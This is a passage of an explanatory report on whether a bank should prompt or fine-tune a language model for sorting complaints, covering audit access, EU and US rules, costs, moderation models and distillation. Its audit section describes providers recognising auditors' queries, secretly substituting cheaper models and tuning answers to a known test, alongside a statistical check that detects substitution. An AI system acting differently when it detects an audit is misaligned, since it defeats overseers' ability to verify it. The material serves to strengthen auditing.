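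A training file also contains personal data. If the bank has to erase one customer's complaint, it can remove that complaint from a prompt's examples immediately. A tuned model may have retained some of the complaint's details, and the dependable way to remove them is to retrain the model without the complaint.

### Secret and changing prompts

If the bank buys a finished sorter from a software company, the company may treat its system prompt as a trade secret. It could give the bank a signed checksum of each version, which is close to what Ojewale and colleagues suggest for organisations that can't share their logs. A regulator who later reads the prompt in confidence can confirm that it is the version the company used. Until someone reads the prompt, the bank can confirm from the checksum that it hasn't changed but can't tell whether it is any good.

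Many systems also assemble a new prompt for every request, so the bank should record the complete prompt just before its software sends it. With 1,000 examples in each prompt, that would take about 6 gigabytes a day, so it makes sense to store the fixed part once per version and, for each request, log only the parts that vary and a checksum of the whole prompt. This record may still be incomplete for a hosted model, because the provider can add its own instructions after the request arrives.

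### Auditors who see only inputs and outputs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. The last column applies them to the bank.

| Access | What the auditor can use | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | inputs and outputs | send in test complaints and count the errors |
| Grey-box | some internal numbers, such as probabilities | measure how close Fraud came to winning |
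| White-box | weights and internal calculations, with the ability to fine-tune | search systematically for complaints that cause errors |
| Outside-the-box | code, documents, data and internal test results | read the prompt history and the log |

They argue that black-box access is too weak for a rigorous audit. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can test, so the result depends on which ones the auditor thinks of. For example, if an auditor sends 1,000 complaints and never finds a certain kind of error, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (the usual 95% upper limit is roughly $3/n$ for $n$ complaints). That would be 30 complaints a day at this bank. The limit also holds only if the test complaints resemble real ones. A developer who knows the test can also correct the model's answers on it without fixing the underlying fault.

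Casper and colleagues add that explanations based on changing the input often fail to identify causes, as removal tests can when two examples overlap.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, because it gives concrete evidence about the actual system and works for any kind of model. The two positions are compatible, since both leave room for stronger access. But the paper also claims that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice, which is too strong if a provider can recognise the auditor's queries.

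*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines that possibility. A provider might quietly replace the advertised model with a cheaper one, send suspected test queries to the real model, or mix answers from both. Customers can't inspect the weights or the servers, so they have few ways to check.

For open-weight models there is a statistical check. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), the auditor compares the service with a trusted copy of the model:

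1. Send an ordinary prompt to the service and record its answer.
2. Run the same prompt many times on the trusted copy.
3. Give every answer a numerical score and find the rank of the service's answer among the copy's answers.
4. Repeat with other prompts and check whether the ranks are evenly spread.

If the same model produced both sets of answers, every rank is equally likely, so a surplus of high or low ranks is evidence of a substitution. The researchers tried the test on Gemma-2-9B and a version with weights rounded to 4 bits, a fairly subtle change. Using ordinary prompts makes the audit harder for a provider to recognise. But the method needs a trusted copy of the model, so a bank can't use it on a closed commercial model.

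Developers can give auditors stronger access without handing over the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their tests through an interface or at the developer's premises, as nuclear inspectors do, with confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors. For this bank, outside-the-box access is probably more useful than access to the weights, since current methods can't trace how a large model processes a single complaint. The bank can also grant it without the provider's permission, at least for its own prompts, tests and logs.

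### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act puts most of its record-keeping duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists the uses that count, and the National Law Review gives employment, education and credit assessment as examples. For such a system, the main duties are these:

- **Logging.** Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically over its lifetime. Under Articles 19 and 26, the system's provider and the organisation using it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them as part of the records that financial law already requires.
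- **Documentation.** Article 11 and Annex IV require the provider to describe how it built the system, including how it used or modified models from other companies, along with its data, changes and signed test reports. Article 18 requires it to keep these documents for ten years.
- **Explanation.** Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on most kinds of Annex III system significantly and adversely affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision.

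For most systems, Article 12 of the EU AI Act gives the purposes of logs but doesn't list their fields, so it doesn't explicitly require the full prompt. Without the prompt, though, an organisation would struggle to reconstruct a prompted decision. Article 86 doesn't require anyone to trace an answer through the model's weights. A lender could meet it using the log and the reasons a person relied on, but shouldn't simply pass on the model's own explanation, which may leave out what influenced the answer.

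Most of these duties don't apply yet, because an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on July 27, 2026 and postponed them. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and August 2, 2028 for AI covered by the product laws in Annex I, such as those on machinery. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the delay covers most of the high-risk duties in Chapter III. The right to an explanation is in Chapter IX, so a lender shouldn't assume without legal advice that the later date applies to that right.

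The complaint sorter is probably outside these rules. Sending a complaint to a department isn't one of the uses in Annex III, and the entry on creditworthiness excludes systems that detect financial fraud. If the bank used the same model to decide which customers could borrow, that system would be high-risk whether the bank prompted or fine-tuned the model.

### When a change counts as a modification

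The AI Act has separate rules for companies that provide general-purpose models, such as the makers of GPT and Gemini. A company that fine-tunes one of these models could in principle become the provider of a new model and have to document it. The Commission's guidelines, as PYMNTS quotes them, limit this to changes that significantly alter the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk".

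The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original model. Even then, the company has to document only its own changes and new training data. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* from artificialintelligenceact.eu also lists fixed thresholds for when the original model's training computation is unknown, the lower of which is a third of $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations.

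The bank is nowhere near it. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so three passes over 1,000 complaints of 150 tokens with an 8-billion-weight model take

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times 450{,}000 \approx 2.2 \times 10^{16}$$

operations, about 1.5 million times below the lower threshold (illustrative). The guidelines aren't legally binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

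A prompt change uses no training computation, so it can't make the bank a model provider under this test. But the Act also regulates complete AI systems, and a prompt change can matter there. Article 3's definition of a "substantial modification" doesn't mention weights and covers any change to a system that its provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

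Suppose a lender uses a high-risk system to summarise loan applications for the staff who assess them, and someone adds a sentence to the prompt telling the system to recommend approval or refusal. That could well be a substantial modification, whereas correcting a spelling mistake wouldn't be. Under Article 25, a company can also become the provider of a high-risk system by giving a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose, and a prompt may be enough to do that. A lender therefore can't avoid the duties on high-risk systems by choosing prompting over fine-tuning.

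### Guidance for banks in the United States

US banks used the model risk guidance SR 11-7 from 2011 until April 17, 2026, when the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it. The Federal Reserve released the new guidance jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The OCC withdrew its own copy of the 2011 text the same day in *Model Risk Management* (2026).

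The new guidance recommends testing before use, independent challenge, monitoring and adequate documentation. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors won't criticize a bank just for ignoring it, but they can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

A footnote excludes generative AI and AI agents from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks should instead use their general risk management to determine the right controls. The exclusion depends on the kind of model, so fine-tuning a generative model to output four queue names probably wouldn't bring it under the guidance. A small classifier that can't generate text could be covered if it meets the guidance's definition of a model as a complex quantitative method. When the three regulators published the guidance, they planned to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI,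 including generative AI, according to the OCC.

The OCC filled part of the gap on November 4, 2026 with a framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is the agency's new name for AI, following an executive order. The framework applies mainly to generative AI and agents. Its covered uses include customer service, so it would apply to the complaint sorter at a bank the OCC supervises. One of its sixteen components is "Documentation & Auditability". The framework bases the strength of controls on the consequences of failure, not on how advanced the technology is.

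Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, stresses that the framework creates no enforceable requirements. The framework does indicate what examiners may look for. For example, a bank may document what the system is for, which data it can use and when a person must review its work, both before deployment and after any material change. A prompt edit that adds a fifth queue could be a material change even though the weights stay the same. The framework also treats prompts, outputs and logs as data the bank has to manage.

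*U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that during routine examinations, the OCC and the Federal Reserve already question banks about AI governance, suppliers and ways to shut systems down. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) explains that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have their own list of questions and documents. The bank could prepare by giving someone outside the project a single complaint number and asking them to reconstruct the decision from the log alone.

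## Choosing between prompting, fine-tuning and a combination

A prompt is quick to write and costs nothing to throw away, so the bank should start with one and train a model only for a specific reason. These checks begin with the ones that can rule a method out and end with the one that usually affects only the price:

1. Find out which models the bank can tune. For a new customer, the choice is probably between prompting a leading commercial model and training a smaller open-weight one. If the bank can't accept a provider's retirement dates, it needs downloaded weights whichever method it uses.
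2. Ask what record an outsider will demand. If an ombudsman has to read the rules that applied on a given day, those rules belong in the prompt, even if the bank also tunes the model.
3. Estimate how often the rules will change. Relabelling, retraining and testing can take weeks, so a tuned model suits rules that last much longer than that.
4. Count the labelled examples. With fewer than about 30, use a prompt. With 100 or more, test both methods, since fine-tuning had usually caught up or moved ahead by then in the matched comparisons.
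5. Measure how much the answers vary. Tuning can steady a small model that is sensitive to wording, but removing rerun variation takes control of the server.
6. Set a limit on response time. Long prompts and written reasoning both cause delay, and a small tuned model needs neither.
7. Work out the cost at the expected volume.

The imaginary bank has 1,000 complaints to learn from, rules that change perhaps twice a year, and customers who won't notice if sorting takes five seconds. These conditions allow either method. The bank could keep using a prompted sorter while it trains a small open-weight model, then switch if the tuned model does clearly better on several hundred new complaints. A bank that had to stop a suspicious card payment within a tenth of a second would have much less choice.

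### What thirty examples cost

Suppose the bank's best prompt contains 30 examples of 150 tokens each. They add 4,500 tokens to every complaint, or 45 million tokens a day. At $1 per million tokens, that costs $45 a day. If fine-tuning costs $2,000 and makes the examples unnecessary, it pays for itself in 44 days. (All the prices and totals here are illustrative, including those in the table below.)

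Some providers charge less for text repeated across requests, because they can store the model's calculations for it. If stored text costs a tenth of the normal price, the examples cost $4.50 a day and fine-tuning takes 444 days to pay for itself. A provider could easily retire a hosted model before then.

In general, the number of days is

$$d^* = \frac{F}{C_{\text{prompt}} - C_{\text{tuned}}}$$

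where $F$ is the cost of fine-tuning and the two $C$s are the daily bills. Besides the examples, each prompted complaint needs 200 tokens for the instructions and the complaint itself.

| Prices | Prompted, per day | Tuned, per day | Days to pay back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token costs $1 per million | $47.00 | $2.00 | 44 |
| Stored examples cost a tenth | $6.50 | $2.00 | 444 |
| Stored examples cost a tenth, and the tuned model costs $3.75 per million but needs no instructions | $6.50 | $5.63 | about 2,290 |
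| No discount, and the tuned model runs on a rented server at $2 an hour | $47.00 | $48.00 | never |

The bank should therefore look up the actual discount for stored text, the tuned model's price per token and the cost of keeping a server running. It should also check how long the provider stores text and whether it charges for storage. With a complaint arriving every nine seconds on average, stored examples would rarely expire during the day. If the model reasons before it answers, the length of its output also affects the cost, since providers usually charge more for output tokens than for input tokens.

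The result scales with volume. To recover its costs within a year, the bank would need about 1,200 complaints a day at full price, or 12,200 with the discount. Each retraining after a rule change also adds to $F$.

At this volume, though, errors probably cost more than tokens. One percentage point of accuracy is 100 complaints a day. If redirecting each misrouted complaint costs $5 in staff time, a one-point improvement saves $500 a day and repays the $2,000 in four days. The bank should find out which sorter is more accurate before it spends much time on token prices.

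### Companies that train their own models

*What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) describes several companies that went well beyond task fine-tuning. They took an open-weight model, continued its pretraining on their own material and then trained it for particular jobs. The figures it reports are the companies' own claims.

Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research software, first tried commercial models and fairly simple LoRA training. The tuned models improved on the target tasks but got worse at other things. The company then trained a model on 200 billion tokens that included legal, regulatory and news text. The final run cost less than $450,000 in computing, but Joel Hron, the company's technology chief, puts the cost of the whole two-year effort at roughly $40 million. Around 30 scientists and engineers worked on the project, and the company could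 also draw on more than 3,000 legal and tax experts.

Even after that investment, the model handles only 5 to 10% of the processing in CoCounsel, the company's legal assistant. It mainly reviews large collections of documents, such as contracts in a takeover, while commercial models do much of the other work. This fits the cost calculation, because training makes the most sense for a narrow job that a company repeats often.

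C3 AI, a business software company, has a programming system whose rules don't appear in public training data. On the company's internal coding test, models that could look up relevant documents passed 11% of the time. Giving leading models agents and tools raised that to around 60%, but each response took about two minutes. These results explain why C3 AI wanted to train its own model, but they don't measure how much the training helped. A complaint sorter is an easier case because a page of instructions can define its four queues.

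C3 AI has repeated its training across five generations as better open-weight models have appeared. A company that makes the same choice should budget for retraining and keep the data and tests that make it possible.

### Moderation by written policy

Online platforms have plenty of labelled posts, which favours fine-tuning, but they often change their rules, which favours prompting. A traditional moderation classifier learns from thousands of posts that people have labelled under a policy, but is not given the policy. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two open-weight reasoning models that read a written policy along with each post. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the example of a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating. If its first definition of cheating catches too many innocent posts, the forum can rewrite it and try again the same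 day.

These models depend on fine-tuning too. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner, the internal tool they are based on, by rewarding it for matching experts' judgments under a given policy. This training teaches the general skill of applying a policy, so users can supply the specific policy in the prompt.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the larger model with three others. In the first test, a model gets several policies at once and has to label a post correctly under all of them. The other two use F1, which for a classifier combines precision (the share of flagged posts that really break the rules) and recall (the share of rule-breaking posts that it flags):

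$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

| Model | Right under every policy (%) | F1 on OpenAI's 2022 test (%) | F1 on ToxicChat (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the policy training | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |

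The first column makes the results look worse than they are. For example, if a model were right 86% of the time on each of five policies and its errors were independent, it would get all five right only 47% of the time.

None of the four is a traditional classifier, so the table doesn't show whether a written policy beats labelled data. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still do better, but gives no figures. It recommends gpt-oss-safeguard when rules change quickly, labels are scarce, a subject is too subtle for a small classifier, or a good explanation matters more than speed. OpenAI combines the two approaches in areas such as biology and self-harm, using small classifiers to pick out relevant content and Safety Reasoner to review it. In some product launches, this kind of reasoning has used as much as 16% of total compute.

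OpenAI warns that the model's written reasoning can misstate the policy it was asked to apply, so a log should include the policy itself.

#### Whether the model follows an edited policy

Editing a policy helps only if the model's decisions change with it. *SingGuard* (2026) explains that moderation models often learn to give certain kinds of content fixed labels, so a new policy in the prompt may have little effect. It proposes training on the same content under different policies, with the correct label worked out afresh for each. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method, called contradictory example training, and reports that its model, with 9 billion weights, equals or beats leading models in seven areas of harm. Chakrabarti and Willner work for a company, Zentropi, and their four co-authors are at Stanford University. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi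 and colleagues, 2026) claims that a model with 3 billion weights can match or beat much larger ones trained on a fixed set of rules.

An outside test was less encouraging. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky by hand and gave models the network's rules. These are the F1 scores on 1,000 randomly chosen posts:

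| System | F1 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5, full written policy | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5, typical past decisions as examples | 0.59 |
| Llama 4, full written policy | 0.44 |
| Llama Guard, built on Llama 4, full written policy | 0.24 |
| Bluesky's own moderation | 0.22 |
| Llama Guard, its built-in rules | 0.14 |
| Shieldstral, full written policy | 0.13 |

Llama Guard's safety training made it worse at applying someone else's rules, and giving it those rules recovered only part of the loss. Shieldstral, which its developers trained to accept new policies, flagged 34% of the random posts, while people judged only 2.7% harmful. That 2.7% amounts to fewer than 30 posts, so small differences in the table mean little. On posts that Bluesky had already moderated, Shieldstral did about as well as the general model it was built on.

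Gemini scored almost the same with the written policy as with the examples, but the examples cost 2.7 times as much. With GPT-5.6, they cost 32 times as much. The difference is partly due to images in many of the examples, so it should be smaller for a bank's text complaints. Detailed rules about what each label covers and excludes also helped, roughly halving the share of posts the models flagged.

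#### What happens after a policy change

*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li et al., 2026) provides the direct comparison with a model trained on labels. The researchers, who work at or with the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu, used 50,000 of its posts about conflict between men and women. Expert moderators sorted the posts into four levels of risk. A revised policy then added exceptions that changed the labels of 10,000 posts.

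The researchers' own method, CaseLaw, turns a post into a structured summary, finds the 16 most similar past cases and takes a vote among the current labels of those that are similar enough. If none is similar enough, a person decides. To change the policy, moderators relabel the affected cases. The table gives precision, averaged over the four levels.

| Method | Original policy | Revised policy |
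|---|---|---|
| Written policy in the prompt | 49.8 | 45.9 |
| Fixed set of past cases to draw examples from | 64.9 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2 | 65.1 |
| CaseLaw | 84.6 | 82.9 |

The fine-tuned model lost 12 points after the change but still far outperformed prompting with the written policy. With boundaries this subtle, the model evidently learned something from 40,000 training examples that the written policy didn't convey. You'd expect a drop of this size from a model that had learned the old labels, and retraining it on the new ones might recover most of the loss.

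When the policy changes, CaseLaw doesn't need retraining, but moderators still have to relabel cases. If the changes were spread evenly, they would have to revise about 8,000 of its 40,000 stored cases, and the same labels could be used to retrain a fine-tuned model. CaseLaw also relies on a summarising model that the researchers trained on 100,000 annotated posts. They call the method training-free because they don't have to retrain this model when the policy changes.

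The method does have an unusual advantage for auditing. The votes determine the answer, so a list of the cases that voted is a faithful explanation of the final step. An auditor can check each precedent and correct a bad one, but can't see why the software rated two posts as similar. An edit to a written policy takes effect immediately, but the platform still needs freshly labelled posts to find out whether it worked.

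A model can also offer a choice between a quick label and a label with reasons. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a small model that accepts a custom policy and has a fast mode for filtering and a slower one that writes out reasons for review. The bank could similarly log reasons only for disputed complaints, provided it checks those reasons before relying on them.

### Tuning the prompt and the weights in turn

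The simplest combination is to improve the prompt, then train the model with that prompt in place. Ziems, Soylu and colleagues tested this in *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (2025), using two models with 8 billion weights each on three tasks, including classifying bank customers' questions. A program rewrote the prompts, then reinforcement learning changed the weights. On average, the combination improved results by 11% over the original models, 5% over better prompts alone and 3% over training alone.

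Those gains are smaller than those Bornschein and colleagues got by training on prompts that contain examples, but the tasks and training methods differ. In both cases, training adapts the weights to a particular form of prompt, so if the bank changes the weights or the prompt, it should test them together again.

### Training a model to act as if the prompt were there

A bank with a good long prompt may want the same behaviour without paying for the text each time. Context distillation trains a model without the prompt to imitate one that has it. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, do this in four steps:

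1. Give the model being trained a case $x$ without the instructions $I$, and let it write an answer $y$.
2. Give a fixed copy of the model the instructions, the case and that same answer.
3. At each token, compare the probabilities that the two models assign to the possible next tokens.
4. Adjust the first model's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the second's.

The loss for an answer is the average difference over its tokens:

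$$\frac{1}{|y|} \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\Big( p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}; \theta) \,\Big\|\, p(\cdot \mid I, x, y_{<t}; \theta_0) \Big)$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. The method needs no labels, so the bank could train on last month's complaints, but the trained model would also reproduce the prompted model's mistakes.

The trained models did better than the prompted ones they imitated. These are percentages of correct answers on 500 medical questions and 500 items for safety classification:

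| Model | Medical, prompted | Medical, trained | Safety, prompted | Safety, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | 66.4 | 76.3 | 69.5 | 83.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 72.2 | 76.7 | 75.3 | 79.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 52.6 | 62.3 | 72.7 | 78.1 |

Each score has a margin of error of about four points, but the imitator wins all six comparisons. This may be because a small model follows a long prompt unevenly, and training on many cases makes its behaviour more consistent. If so, a large model that already follows its prompt well would gain less from the training.

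A related method trains the examples instead of the model. When a model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate numbers for every token. *Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the stored numbers for a set of examples and adjusts them so that the model predicts the examples' answers better. It hides each example while training on it so that the model can't look up the answer. On BIG-Bench Hard, with ten examples per task, this raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-weight model from 50.4% to 57.9%, compared with 51.7% for LoRA. Training took about seven seconds per task. The weights stay at $\theta_0$, but the adjusted numbers no longer correspond to any text a person could read.

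### Writing weights directly from a text

Ordinary training changes a model's weights through many small steps. In *SHINE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a second network that reads a text and produces LoRA weights for it in one pass. They tested it by asking the model questions about a passage it could no longer see, and scored the answers by word overlap with the correct ones.

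| Method | F1 | Preparation | Time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passage | 23.2 | none | 11.0 s |
| Passage in the prompt | 69.4 | none | 14.2 s |
| Fine-tuning on questions about the passage | 33.0 | 29.3 s | 11.0 s |
| SHINE | 55.6 | 0.3 s | 11.0 s |

SHINE does far better here than quick fine-tuning but a good deal worse than leaving the passage in the prompt. It does worse on longer texts, and its standard version accepts only 1,150 tokens, enough for about seven of the bank's examples. It would suit a service that handles many questions about one short document, where some mistakes are acceptable. A bank that uses the same rules all year has time for the slower training.

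In November 2026, Skianis and Likas gave leading models access to a small model's weights and 16 examples of a task, and let them overwrite any of the weights without using ordinary training. The runs that finished averaged between 88.5% and 93.0% on the six word and number tasks, depending on which of four models did the editing. This was about the same as prompting (89.3%) or LoRA (87.9%) with the same examples. A run cost around $1 with GPT-6 Astra and $4 to $7 with the others.

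The comparison favors the editors because they could use their own knowledge, such as the names of capital cities. When the editors could use only the 16 examples as task data, GPT-6 Astra's average fell from 92.6% to 81.0%. Some of the larger edits also damaged the small model's general use of language.

The edits were fragile, too. When the researchers presented the tasks as questions and answers, accuracy after Claude Fable 5.1's edits fell to 13%, compared with 89% for ordinary prompting. Many edits detected the prompt's format and then added a fixed signal for the task, so a new format didn't trigger them. Edits designed for four known wordings did much better, averaging 78% across them. Editing weights isn't yet a sensible way to build a complaint sorter, but it produced some weights that are unusually easy to interpret. Fable 5.1's typical edit changed only about 8,500 of 494 million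 weights. In 37 of 47 edits with a recognisable structure, that structure alone kept at least 90% of the accuracy.

### What remains readable

The combinations leave an auditor with different evidence:

| Method | What an outsider can read | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning prompt and weights in turn | the full prompt that the model receives | how far training changed the model's response to it |
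| Context distillation | the original prompt, if the bank kept it | whether the tuned model still follows each line |
| Context Tuning | the original examples | what the adjusted numbers now represent |
| SHINE | the text that produced the weights, which an auditor with the same software can use to generate them again | which parts of the text the weights retained |
| Weight editing | the editor's log, and the changed numbers if the edit is small | how a large edit works |

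Once a prompt has been trained into the weights, editing the document has no effect until someone retrains the model. The document may describe what the bank intended while the sorter does something slightly different. The bank can measure the difference by running the prompted and tuned versions on the same 1,000 unlabelled complaints. If they agree on 97% (illustrative), the tuned version sends about 300 customers a day to a different queue than the prompted version would have. Staff should read a sample of those complaints before the bank tells an auditor that the document describes its sorter.
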